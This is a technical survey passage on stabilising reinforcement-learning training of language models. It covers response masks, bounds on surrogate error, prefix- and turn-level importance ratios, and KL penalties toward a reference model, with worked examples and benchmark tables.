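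Qwen used GSPO for its Qwen3 models in mid-2025 and then SAPO for its Qwen3-VL vision-language models, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) confirms. Its choice for 2026 is less clear, because its summaries of two Qwen3.5 models don't name the objective. The summary of the 9-billion-parameter model emphasises the scale of reinforcement learning, and that of the 397-billion-parameter model also mentions asynchronous training and "million-agent environments". *Qwen3.5*, an article on the Hugging Face site about the model's design, calls the details sparse. Qwen3.5 is also no longer the newest generation, since *Yuheng* (2026), a paper on measuring progress in tasks, dates Qwen3.8-Max to August 2026.

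## Keeping or discarding whole responses

GSPO drops a response when its average log-ratio moves too far, but a large change to one token can have little effect on that average. Other methods also make one decision per response, but with different tests and a different justification. A token mask removes the gradient of a badly mismatched token, but the rollout policy had already generated the rest of the response from a prefix containing that token. In *FlashREINFORCE*, which describes a training method from NVIDIA, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the later tokens still enter the update, conditioned on prefixes that the current policy may hardly ever reach. On this view, the trainer should discard the whole response.

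### The weight of the remaining tokens

Suppose one token in a 10,000-token response had a probability of 0.9 under the rollout policy and has 0.001 under the current policy, while all other probabilities are unchanged. The whole response is then about 900 times less likely under the current policy, so its ratio is about 0.0011, and the exact gradient gives every token in it that weight. A token mask leaves the other 9,999 tokens with a weight of 1, while discarding the response gives them a weight of 0, which is much closer to the exact value.

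If the token's probability has instead risen from 0.001 to 0.9, the exact weight is 900, and discarding the response is the worse approximation. But such responses are rare. The average response ratio under the rollout policy is 1, so at most one response in 900 can have a ratio of 900 or more. There is no such limit on very low ratios. A batch can therefore contain many responses whose probability has fallen sharply, but few whose probability has risen this much. This is a good argument for discarding whole responses, and it does not depend on any guarantee about the reward.

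Trust Region Masking (TRM), from Li and colleagues, also discards whole responses. Their paper uses a fall in a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001 to show how PPO can admit a token with a weight of about 900, but it inverts the ratio. The correct ratio is about 0.0011. PPO would use that as the token's weight if the advantage were positive, and clipping would remove the token's gradient if the advantage were negative. The danger they describe comes from tokens that have a low probability in the inference engine and a high probability in the training engine.

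### How the error bound grows with length

TRM's theoretical case rests on how far the token-level surrogate can be from the true change in reward. At each position, the surrogate measures the current policy's gain on prefixes from the rollout policy, although the current policy would produce different prefixes. Let $D_{\max}$ again be the largest next-token TV after any prefix, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. The gain at one position is at most $2D_{\max}$, and the two policies' distributions over prefixes at position $t$ differ by a TV of at most $(t-1)D_{\max}$. The error at that position is at most twice the product of these two quantities. Adding up all $T$ positions gives the classical bound, the same one that Qi and colleagues prove for DPPO:

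$$|\text{error}|\le 4D_{\max}^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)=2T(T-1)D_{\max}^2\le T(T-1)K_{\max}$$

$K_{\max}$ is the largest next-token KL divergence from the rollout policy to the current one. The last step uses Pinsker's inequality. For 4,096 tokens and a $K_{\max}$ of 0.0001, the bound is 1,677.

Li and colleagues tighten the estimate of how far the prefixes have shifted by adding up KL divergences along the prefix and applying Pinsker's inequality once to the total. The estimate then grows with the square root of the prefix's length. Two further bounds use the divergence between the policies over complete responses, measured in KL ($K_{\text{resp}}$) or TV ($D_{\text{resp}}$). The example sets $K_{\text{resp}}$ to 0.01 and $D_{\text{resp}}$ to 0.05, with $D_{\max}$ at 0.005 for the TV bound.

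| Bound | Formula | Value in the example | Divergence that brings it below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T(T-1)K_{\max}$ | 1,677 | $K_{\max}$ below 0.00000006 |
| KL along the prefix | $\tfrac43T^{3/2}K_{\max}$ | 35.0 | $K_{\max}$ below 0.0000029 |
| KL over the response | $2T\sqrt{K_{\max}K_{\text{resp}}}$ | 8.2 | for example, $K_{\max}$ of 0.000012 and $K_{\text{resp}}$ of 0.0012 |
| TV over the response | $4TD_{\max}D_{\text{resp}}$ | 4.1 | for example, $D_{\max}$ of 0.0024 and $D_{\text{resp}}$ of 0.024 |

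The fall from 1,677 to 35.0 comes from better mathematics, since both bounds use only $K_{\max}$. The lower values also require that most positions have hardly changed. A $K_{\text{resp}}$ of 0.01 over 4,096 tokens is an average KL of about 0.0000024 per token, roughly one-fortieth of the maximum.

Li and colleagues call their guarantee "non-vacuous", but in this example even the tightest bound is four times the maximum reward. An update is certain to improve the policy only if the surrogate predicts a gain larger than the bound, and no real gain can exceed 1. The divergences in the last column are so small that, under a $K_{\max}$ of 0.0000029, a token's probability could rise from 0.500 to only about 0.501. Certifying a gain of 0.01 would require a bound a hundred times smaller again.

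### Product, maximum and mean

The oldest of three tests for discarding a response uses the product of its token ratios. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced collapsed training runs at ByteDance to the mismatch between inference and training engines. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO to solve problems over several turns with tools. In four runs, the gradient exploded after a period of stable learning, even when the trainer took only one step on each batch.

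Their method, sequence-level masked importance sampling (Seq-MIS), weights each response by its full ratio $W$ unless the ratio exceeds a limit $C$:

$$\text{weight}=\begin{cases}W&\text{if }W\le C\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad W=\prod_t\rho_t$$

Without the limit, the gradient estimate would be unbiased, as Li and Liu (2025) show in a follow-up post, but its variance can grow exponentially with response length. If the token ratios are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.001, the mean of $W^2$ over 10,000 tokens is $1.001^{10{,}000}$, or about 22,000. The limit controls the variance but introduces bias, because it removes the responses whose probability has risen most. According to *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a set of online notes, masking worked better than cutting large ratios down to $C$, and the masked run surpassed the reward it had reached before collapse.

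TRM instead tests the largest next-token KL in the response. The exact test needs every next-token distribution from the inference engine, which would take about 2 gigabytes for a 10,000-token response at two bytes per number. Li and colleagues therefore also propose a test that uses only the sampled token's ratio $\rho_t$, through $\tfrac12(\ln\rho_t)^2$, but their guarantee does not cover it. With a threshold of 0.05, this version rejects a response if any token's ratio falls outside about 0.73 to 1.37.

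FlashREINFORCE averages the binary KL that DPPO applies to single tokens:

$$\bar D=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the binary KL at position $t$. The trainer discards the response if $\bar D$ exceeds a threshold, which Hu and colleagues set between 0.001 and 0.01 in their reported runs. It weights each token in the remaining responses by that token's own ratio, without clipping. The method generates one response per prompt and trains asynchronously, so a batch mixes short and long responses from several versions of the model.

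Hu and colleagues chose the mean because a product accumulates changes from every token and a maximum can only rise as a response gets longer. As in DPPO, they preferred a divergence to a ratio because ratios exaggerate small changes to rare tokens. The binary KL can underestimate the full KL but never overestimates it, so every rejected response has a mean full KL above the threshold, but some accepted responses may too.

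The next table shows the test results for three changes, with thresholds of 0.05 for the largest KL and 0.001 for the mean. The binary KL is exact under the assumption that the unsampled tokens' probabilities all rise or fall by the same factor.

| Change in the response | Product of ratios | Largest KL | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token of 1,000 falls from 0.9 to 0.001 | 0.0011, kept with almost no weight | 5.89, discarded | 0.0059, discarded |
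| One token of 10,000 falls from 0.9 to 0.001 | 0.0011, kept with almost no weight | 5.89, discarded | 0.0006, kept |
| All 1,000 tokens rise from 0.50 to 0.51 | 400 million, discarded | 0.0002, kept | 0.0002, kept |

Only the product detects many small changes in the same direction. The mean misses a single collapsed token in any response longer than about 5,900 tokens, and unlike those of Seq-MIS, its weights do not compensate for this. A fixed limit on the mean also allows more error in longer responses. Hu and colleagues' bound is proportional to $T^2$ times the mean KL, with the KL at each position taken at the worst prefix, so doubling the length at the same mean KL quadruples the bound. They present the rule as a practical choice guided by the bound, not as a way to enforce it.

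### Why a small average cannot bound the maximum

Li and colleagues prove that a limit on the expected KL over a whole response cannot replace a limit on the maximum next-token KL, because no function of the expected KL can bound the maximum. Suppose the rollout policy reaches one particular prefix with probability $p$, and the next-token KL is 1 after that prefix and 0 after every other. The expected KL over the whole response is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum stays at 1.

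The proof is correct, but it does not show that the maximum is what should be limited. In the example, the policies differ at no more than one position in any response. The sum of $\rho_t-1$ therefore equals the full product minus 1, and the surrogate gives the exact change in expected reward. The surrogate's error depends on interactions between changes at different positions, which a single large change cannot produce.

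An average can also bound the error, so a maximum is not strictly necessary. Hu and colleagues prove such a bound from the expected KL at each position, but it is much looser than Li and colleagues' bounds, which use the maximum. With a total KL of 0.01 over 4,096 tokens and advantages of at most 1, Hu and colleagues' bound can be as high as 579.

### What discarding a response leaves unchanged

Li and colleagues object that token masking "leaves the policy pair" unchanged. It removes terms from the loss, but the rollout and current policies are as far apart as before, so a violated trust region remains violated. The same is true of response masking, which removes more terms from the loss but doesn't change the probabilities that either policy assigns.

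Their paper acknowledges this in a later remark. The guarantee assumes that the KL is below the threshold after every prefix the model could reach, in which case the mask discards nothing. If the assumption fails, the mask discards some responses, but the bound no longer applies. Even a very low rejection rate doesn't guarantee that the masked surrogate is close to the full one, because the discarded responses may have had very large ratios.

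Given that remark, the mask has two uses. It removes extreme responses that would otherwise dominate the gradient, and its rejection rate tests the assumption behind the bound. Li and colleagues recommend keeping at least 70% of responses, but this threshold can serve only as a rough warning sign, because the assumption covers every reachable prefix and a single rejection disproves it.

An appendix gives a guarantee that doesn't need this assumption:

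$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge L_{\text{masked}}(\pi)-B-r-D_{\text{resp}}$$

$L_{\text{masked}}$ is the surrogate's predicted gain on the accepted responses, $B$ bounds its error on them, and $r$ is the share of responses that the mask rejects. If the mask rejects 30%, the predicted gain must exceed 0.3 even without the other terms. Obtaining $B$ without assumptions about unseen text requires every accepted token's log-ratio to lie within $\pm\tau$, and the bound then contains a factor of up to $e^{(T-1)\tau}-1$. For $T = 4{,}096$ tokens and $\tau = 0.001$, this factor can reach 59. The result is sound but too weak to certify a normal update.

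Discarding responses can also unbalance the update. In the earlier mathematics problem, four correct answers had advantages of 0.75 and twelve wrong ones had −0.25, which sum to zero. If the mask removes two of the correct answers after the trainer has computed the advantages, the remaining advantages sum to −1.5. The update then puts more weight on making the model's responses less likely than on making them more likely.

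The case for response masking therefore rests on the weights of the remaining tokens and on experiments, and the guarantee adds little to it.

### Training with response masks

Li and colleagues tested TRM by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and evaluating it on AIME 2025. They tracked the gap between the two engines' average log-probabilities for each response. PPO's clip widened this gap and lowered the score compared with plain token weights. Discarding responses kept the gap bounded and the score rising, whether the limit was 0.05 on the largest KL or 0.001 on the mean.

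With each limit doubled, neither test worked alone, but the two together did. The mean test succeeded just as the maximum test did, although the theory is built around the maximum. The experiments ran far outside the range where the bounds are informative. For a response of 4,096 tokens, a $K_{\max}$ of 0.05 gives a bound of about 2,600 without further information about the response.

The comparison did not include a mask that removes only the offending tokens, so it doesn't show that discarding the whole response was necessary. Hu and colleagues did run a token-by-token version of their test, and training collapsed. *Beyond Precision* (2026) objects that masks and clips are heuristics and can themselves lead to collapse in long runs.

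*CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several response masks. Its own mask, cancellation-aware response masking (CARM), averages the absolute values of the token log-ratios, so increases and decreases cannot cancel as they do in a geometric mean. In one 8,619-token response from the paper's data, about 90% of the total change cancelled out in the geometric mean. *MusaCoder* (2026) had earlier described this cancellation problem in training a model to write programs for graphics chips.

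All of their runs used GRPO with its token clip and differed only in the additional mask. The TRM runs used the sampled-token version.

| Additional mask | Mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B | Mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | Programming, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 64.1% | 58.4% |
| Individual tokens with ratios outside 0.5 to 5 | 36.9% | 57.9% | 65.4% |
| Response, by its largest token change (TRM) | 54.8% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
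| Response, by the geometric mean of its ratios | 61.6% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| Response, by its mean absolute log-ratio (CARM) | 63.5% | 70.4% | 68.3% |

Every response mask beat training without an additional mask, by as much as 20 points on the smaller model. The ranking among the response masks is less certain. Zhang and colleagues tried four or five thresholds for each of the two averages and chose among them by AIME score, but they list only one setting for TRM and one for the token mask. On the 9-billion-parameter model, changing the CARM threshold from 1.02 to 1.025 raised the AIME average from 73.0% to 77.5%, more than the gap between CARM and the geometric mean.

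*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a large production model trained with a response mask, which discards a response only if its advantage is negative and its average log-probability has fallen by more than a threshold since the inference engine generated it. Training therefore stops pushing down failed responses that have already become much less likely. DeepSeek reports that the mask stabilised some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable.

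Zhang and colleagues tested masking only responses with negative advantages on the 9-billion-parameter model. With CARM's test, this gave an AIME average of 60.3%, compared with 75.6% for masking both positive and negative ones and 70.4% for no additional mask. CARM discards more than half of all responses, so applying it only to failures probably removes too much of the negative feedback. DeepSeek's rule uses a different, one-directional test, so this result does not show that DeepSeek's choice was wrong.

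### The cost in data

A test on the worst token becomes harder to pass as responses get longer. If each token fails independently with probability $p$, a response of $T$ tokens passes with probability $(1-p)^T$. The table uses a failure rate of one token in 10,000.

| Response length | Responses that survive | Tokens a token mask would remove, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 90% | 0.1 |
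| 10,000 tokens | 37% | 1 |
| 30,000 tokens | 5% | 3 |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.005% | 10 |

Keeping 90% of 100,000-token responses would require a per-token failure rate of about one in a million. Real failures probably cluster in certain responses, which would allow more of the others to be kept, but longer responses would still be discarded more often.

Discarding whole responses also shifts the training data toward shorter responses, even when they are wrong. If correct solutions to a hard problem take 20,000 tokens and wrong ones stop after 5,000, the mask keeps about 14% of the correct responses and 61% of the wrong ones.

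Li and colleagues recognise this bias and propose two length-neutral tests. The simpler one discards a response if the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ exceeds a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. The other gives more weight to tokens with more text after them. Both remove most of the dependence on length, but because they average over tokens, they can miss a single large change in a long response, which TRM was designed to catch.

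Rules based on averages can also discard much of the data. In Hu and colleagues' earlier runs, a rule that kept only responses with a geometric-mean ratio between 0.999 and 1.001 rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed. GSPO's range is narrower still, but its clip is one-sided and usually doesn't account for the difference between the engines. FlashREINFORCE rejected only 0.13% of responses using the mean binary KL with a threshold of 0.003.

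A high rejection rate does not always harm training. On mathematics, CARM and the geometric-mean mask discarded 52% to 56% of responses on average and still improved accuracy. But the trainer had already generated those responses, so about half of the generation work contributed nothing to the policy update.

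## Sharing one allowance across prefixes, segments and turns

Limits on individual tokens let small changes accumulate, and limits on whole responses can discard thousands of good tokens because of one bad one. Several groups argue that both units are the wrong size. A language model generates tokens in order, so changing the tenth token of a 1,000-token response alters the prefix of the remaining 990 tokens, while changing the 990th alters the prefix of only ten. Some proposals therefore make each token's limit depend on its position and on how much the policy has already changed on the tokens before it. Others group tokens into blocks, lines or conversation turns.

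### Why early changes count for more

Mao and colleagues derive their method, cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimisation (CPPO), from the surrogate's error $\Delta$. In $\Delta$, each token's deviation, $\rho_t-1$, multiplies the combined deviation of the later tokens, $1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j$. The average size of the token's deviation is $2u_t$, where $u_t$ is the expected next-token TV at position $t$. The average size of the later tokens' combined deviation is twice the TV between the two policies' distributions over the remaining text.

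To bound that second distance, imagine both policies writing the remaining text side by side and choosing the same token whenever possible. If no next-token TV exceeds $\ell$, they diverge at each step with a probability of at most $\ell$, and over the $T-t$ remaining tokens with a probability of at most $(T-t)\ell$. If rewards never exceed $\xi$ in absolute size, then

$$|\Delta|\le 4\xi\,\ell\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t)\,u_t$$

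In a 1,000-token response, a shift at the first token therefore has a weight of 999, and the same shift at the 999th token has a weight of 1.

This asymmetry arises partly because the derivation assigns each pair of changes to the earlier token and assumes that the later change is as large as the limit allows. If the TV at each position were the same after every prefix, the bound before this simplification would be $4\xi$ times the sum of $D_iD_j$ over all pairs. Two shifts of 0.1 would then contribute $0.04\xi$, whether they came at tokens 1 and 2 or at tokens 999 and 1,000. The weighted formula gives about $80\xi$ for the early pair, because the weight $T-t$ allows for further shifts of 0.1 at every later position, whether or not they occur.

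### CPPO's two rules

CPPO keeps DPPO's divergence measure and token weights but replaces the uniform threshold. Its position weight falls in a straight line from 1 at the first token to $w_{\min}$ at the last:

$$w_t=1-(1-w_{\min})\frac{t-1}{T-1}$$

The threshold rule requires $w_tD_t\le\delta$. With Mao and colleagues' usual settings of $\delta=0.15$ and $w_{\min}=0.8$, the largest permitted divergence rises from 0.15 at the start of the sequence to 0.1875 at the end. Weights proportional to $T-t$ would make this limit rise far more steeply and leave the last tokens almost unrestricted.

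The prefix rule also limits the average divergence of all the text so far. Together, the two rules require

$$w_tD_t\le\min\big\{\delta,\ \delta+\delta_bW_{t-1}-S_{t-1}\big\}$$

Here $S_{t-1}$ is the sum of the weighted divergences $w_jD_j$ of the earlier tokens, $W_{t-1}$ is the sum of their weights, and $\delta_b$ is the average divergence the trainer permits. As in DPPO, a token that fails the test loses its gradient only if the update would move its ratio further from 1.

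The table works through a five-token response with $\delta_b=0.015$, assuming that every update would move the token's ratio further from 1.

| Token | Divergence | Weight | Weighted divergence | CPPO's limit | Uniform threshold of 0.15 | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.150 | kept | kept |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.038 | 0.105 | kept | kept |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.081 | kept | kept |
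| 4 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.077 | kept | masked |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.0045 | kept | masked |

The fourth token is well within the uniform threshold, but CPPO masks it because the first three have used up much of the allowance. CPPO also masks the fifth token, which has hardly changed, because the fourth token's divergence counts towards the total even though masking removed its gradient.

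In a long response, the initial allowance of $\delta$ matters little, so the rule effectively caps the average divergence of every prefix. Testing only the mean over the whole response is weaker, because many unchanged tokens at the end can offset a large early shift. Mao and colleagues calculate that checking only at the end loosens the error bound by a factor of up to two.

For 1,000 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, these settings reduce the bound from about 45,000 under a uniform threshold to about 5,600, which is still thousands of times the largest possible reward. The case for CPPO therefore depends on experiments, in which it outscored DPPO on all four models tested.

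Mao and colleagues also relaxed the prefix rule for the three base models, whose divergences are very large early in training. They set $\delta_b$ for each response at the 90th percentile of its token divergences, limited to between 0.02 and 0.04. A response with larger divergences can therefore get up to twice the minimum allowance.

### Weighting each token by its prefix

The prefix can determine a token's importance weight as well as its limit. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, propose cumulative token policy optimisation (CTPO), which multiplies the ratios up to and including the current token:

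$$\rho_t^{\text{cum}}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k$$

Suppose the rollout policy starts a response with A or B equally often, while the current policy starts with A 60% of the time. The second token's probabilities have not changed, and its term in the gradient is 1 after A and 0 after B, so the term averages 0.6 under the current policy. Token weighting estimates this average as 0.5, because the second token's own ratio is 1. Weighting by the cumulative ratio, which is 1.2 after A, gives the correct 0.6. GSPO's root of the sequence ratio gives about 0.55 if the response ends after the second token, and closer to 0.5 if it continues.

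The full response ratio would also average 0.6, but later tokens would add noise. The combined ratio of those tokens averages 1 under the rollout policy, whatever the prefix, so CTPO can leave it out without bias. The table shows the variance of each weight in a 10,000-token response, assuming the token ratios are independent and each has a variance of 0.001.

| Position | Token ratio | Cumulative ratio | Response ratio |
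|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.7 | 22,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 147 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

The cumulative ratio is much less noisy than the response ratio early on, but equally noisy by the end.

The proof that it is unbiased also requires a separate advantage for each token, which depends only on the text up to that token. In practice, Zhang, Ye and colleagues give every token in CTPO the advantage of the whole response, as GRPO does. That advantage also depends on the text after the token, which came from the rollout policy, and the weight does not correct for that.

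CTPO's clipping range widens with the square root of the token's position $t$, as FSPO's does with the square root of response length. Its bounds are $e^{-0.025\sqrt t}$ and $e^{0.05\sqrt t}$, or 0.78 to 1.65 at token 100 and 0.11 to 87 at token 8,000, the maximum length in the experiments. With a fixed range of 0.5 to 5, the trainer clipped almost no early tokens and up to 20% of late ones. With the widening range, it clipped about 5% to 10% of tokens throughout.

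On competition mathematics with a Python tool, CTPO averaged 51.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58.8%, 55.5% and 54.6%. But when Zhang, Ye and colleagues gave CTPO a fixed clipping range on the larger model, it scored 55.7%, almost the same as GSPO. Most of CTPO's gain over GSPO on that model therefore came from letting the clipping range widen, and most of that improvement was on one of the four benchmarks.

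*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise found that removing GSPO's importance weight hardly changed its learning curve. But GSPO's weight is always close to 1, so this result is little evidence about cumulative weights, which can be far larger.

CTPO did less well in an outside comparison. In *EPIC*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with eight updates per batch and averaged three runs of each method. CTPO scored 34.0%, ahead of GSPO (32.8%) and GRPO (28.7%) but behind DAPO (35.5%), which uses a raised token clip.

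Their own method, EPIC, scored 39.3%. It gives each prefix a KL allowance that grows in proportion to its length:

$$\bar p_t\,\big(\rho_t^{\text{cum}}-1-\ln\rho_t^{\text{cum}}\big)\le t\,\delta$$

The expression in parentheses, averaged over text from the rollout policy, equals the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over prefixes of length $t$. The factor $\bar p_t$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the rollout policy assigned to the tokens so far. If that mean is 0.5, the paper's settings allow a cumulative ratio of about 0.87 to 1.31 after 10 tokens and 0.16 to 6.9 after 1,000.

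EPIC then uses the $t$-th root of the cumulative ratio as its weight, which is no longer the exact correction from which its derivation starts. Increases and decreases along a prefix can also cancel in its test, whereas CPPO's divergences only add up. The paper's guarantee of improvement does not specifically support this limit, because the guarantee subtracts a penalty from the exact gain and would hold for any non-negative penalty, including zero.

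*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) also starts from the cumulative ratio and shows that the token ratio quickly diverges from it as responses become outdated. Its method, MinPRO, replaces the growing product with a minimum ratio from the prefix.

### Blocks and lines

Defining a variable or writing an equation usually takes several tokens. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models*, therefore treat $K$ consecutive tokens as one action. The product of their ratios varied too much and led to heavy clipping, so their method, multi-token policy gradient optimisation (MPO), uses a weighted geometric mean:

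$$\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{K}\beta_n\ln\rho_{t+n}\Big),\qquad\sum_n\beta_n=1$$

The window moves forward one token at a time, so blocks overlap and the method needs no boundaries. It remains close to a token method, because with five-token blocks and the best weights from the paper's search, the first token still gets about 82% of the total weight. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with MPO solved 84.1% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 80.5% for PPO, a difference of six problems.

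Other methods split a response into separate segments. *SSPO* (2025) splits at line breaks and gives every token in a segment the geometric mean of that segment's ratios. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating an entire chain of reasoning as one unit, and uses entropy to place segment boundaries.

Shorter units make large changes in a single token's probability easier to detect. When one token's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.001 in a 30,000-token response, GSPO's average barely changed. The same fall in a 50-token line changes that line's average log-ratio by −0.136. Clipping the line would also remove only 50 tokens from the gradient.

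### Turns in tool-using agents

A model that works with tools responds in turns. In each turn, it writes some text, such as a search query, and receives a result. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025) traced the collapse of a 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with token-level PPO. Most of the clipped tokens were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets around a search request. After about 250 steps, the model increasingly broke the required format, its tool calls failed, and its success rate collapsed.

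They replaced each token's ratio with the geometric mean of the ratios in its turn and clipped that mean. The gradient also averages the critic's advantages over the turn. If a two-token turn has advantages of 0.5 and −0.35, each token receives 0.075. GSPO-token, from Zheng and colleagues, would keep the two advantages separate.

Turn-level ratios reduced the size of the gradient by several orders of magnitude, but performance still sometimes dropped sharply. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the gradient that clipping removed and, when it exceeded 1, divided the update by it.

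They also scaled down unreliable updates in the same way in GRPO, without turn-level ratios. That version averaged 55.3% on medical questions, compared with 53.9% for the turn-level PPO version and 51.6% for GSPO. The scaling may therefore have mattered more than using the turn as the unit.

*A$^2$TGPO* (2026) also clips turn-level ratios, but varies the clipping range with each turn's estimated information gain. This lets the policy change more on informative turns and less on uninformative or misleading ones.

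All these ratios must leave out the text that tools return. The model reads a web page, but the policy did not choose the page's words. If $h_k$ is the conversation before turn $k$, $y^k$ is the model's text, $o^k$ is the tool's output, and $E$ is the probability that the tool returns it, then the ratio for the whole conversation is

$$\prod_k\frac{\pi(y^k\mid h_k)\,E(o^k\mid h_k,y^k)}{\mu(y^k\mid h_k)\,E(o^k\mid h_k,y^k)}=\prod_k\frac{\pi(y^k\mid h_k)}{\mu(y^k\mid h_k)}$$

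The tool behaves the same way under both policies, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio. A trainer that scored the page with the language model would be measuring how well the model predicts web pages. If each of a page's 1,950 tokens became 0.1% more probable, the cumulative ratio would rise about sevenfold, even though the agent's choices had not changed.

Including tool text would also distort averages. Suppose the model writes a 50-token query in which every ratio is 1.02. Counting the 1,950 page tokens at a ratio of 1 would reduce the turn's average to 1.0005, making the change hard to see. In CPPO, the same tokens would increase the prefix allowance by as much as 29 without using any of it.

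### Boundaries, position and tuning

Where a response is divided into segments can determine which tokens train the model, even when the division is unrelated to the model's reasoning. Suppose two 100-token steps from a correct answer have average ratios of 1.001 and 1/1.001. If a line break separated them, the first would lose its gradient under GSPO's narrow range. If they were on a single line, their average would be exactly 1, and both would be kept. Turns are less arbitrary because the exchange with the tool defines them, but one may be a 20-token query and another a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. Averaging over the longer turn hides local changes, as it does in GSPO.

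Position is a crude measure of importance. The last digit of an answer can decide the whole reward, and an agent may take its only irreversible action in its final turn, yet CPPO applies its loosest threshold at these points. Mao and colleagues found that assigning the same thresholds to random positions worked less well than keeping them in order, but they tested this on one 1.7-billion-parameter model, with thresholds that differed by at most 25%.

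Each scheme also adds settings. CPPO needs a prefix allowance and a minimum weight, CTPO needs a rate at which its range widens, and MPO needs a block length and two parameters for its weights. Small changes to CPPO's settings had little effect on its scores on a small model, but MPO's accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 78.9% across nine combinations of its weight parameters.

Developers of large models have mostly kept to simpler units. Among the recent models that Li, Wu and colleagues list, Ling-2.6, Qwen-AgentWorld and Harvey Tenet clip whole responses with GSPO, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip individual tokens.

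## Penalising distance from a fixed reference model

A penalty on distance from a reference model restrains the policy's total drift over a run, whereas a limit around the rollout policy resets with every batch. The original penalty applies to the distribution over complete responses. Many trainers instead calculate it one token at a time, which leads to a different final policy.

### The best policy under the penalty

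The trainer maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the best policy, define a candidate that reweights each response by the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

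Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $R(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the model explores perfectly.

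Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. The table shows the best policy for several values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 39.0% | 43.4% | 17.7% | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 51.5% | 46.6% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0.94 | 1.38 |
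| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 2.30 |

The preferred response changes from B to C as $\beta$ falls. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that two responses become equally probable when their reward difference equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of their probability ratio under the reference model. B and C are therefore equally probable when $0.2=\beta\ln 3$, which gives a $\beta$ of about 0.18. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about 10⁴³, so a small error in the reward can decide which response the model gives.

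If two responses earn the same reward, the penalty preserves their relative odds. If B and C both earned 1, B would stay three times as probable as C at every $\beta$. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct method more probable relative to a common one. *SAGE* (2026) likewise concludes that the penalty stabilises training but reduces exploration. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of each good but rare response by $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much rarer it is than the most common good response. This makes all good responses equally probable at the optimum.

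### Charging a token for later divergence

Let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so its log-ratio is the sum of the $\ell_t$. Averaging over responses from the current policy gives the chain rule:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\ell_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_tD_t(s_t)\Big]$$

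Here $D_t(s_t)$ is the next-token KL after prefix $s_t$, which is the average of $\ell_t$ over the possible next tokens.

The response's KL is therefore the expected sum of the token KLs, but its gradient is not the expected sum of their gradients. Changing a token's probability changes the divergence at that position, and it also changes which prefixes the model reaches later. The full gradient includes both effects:

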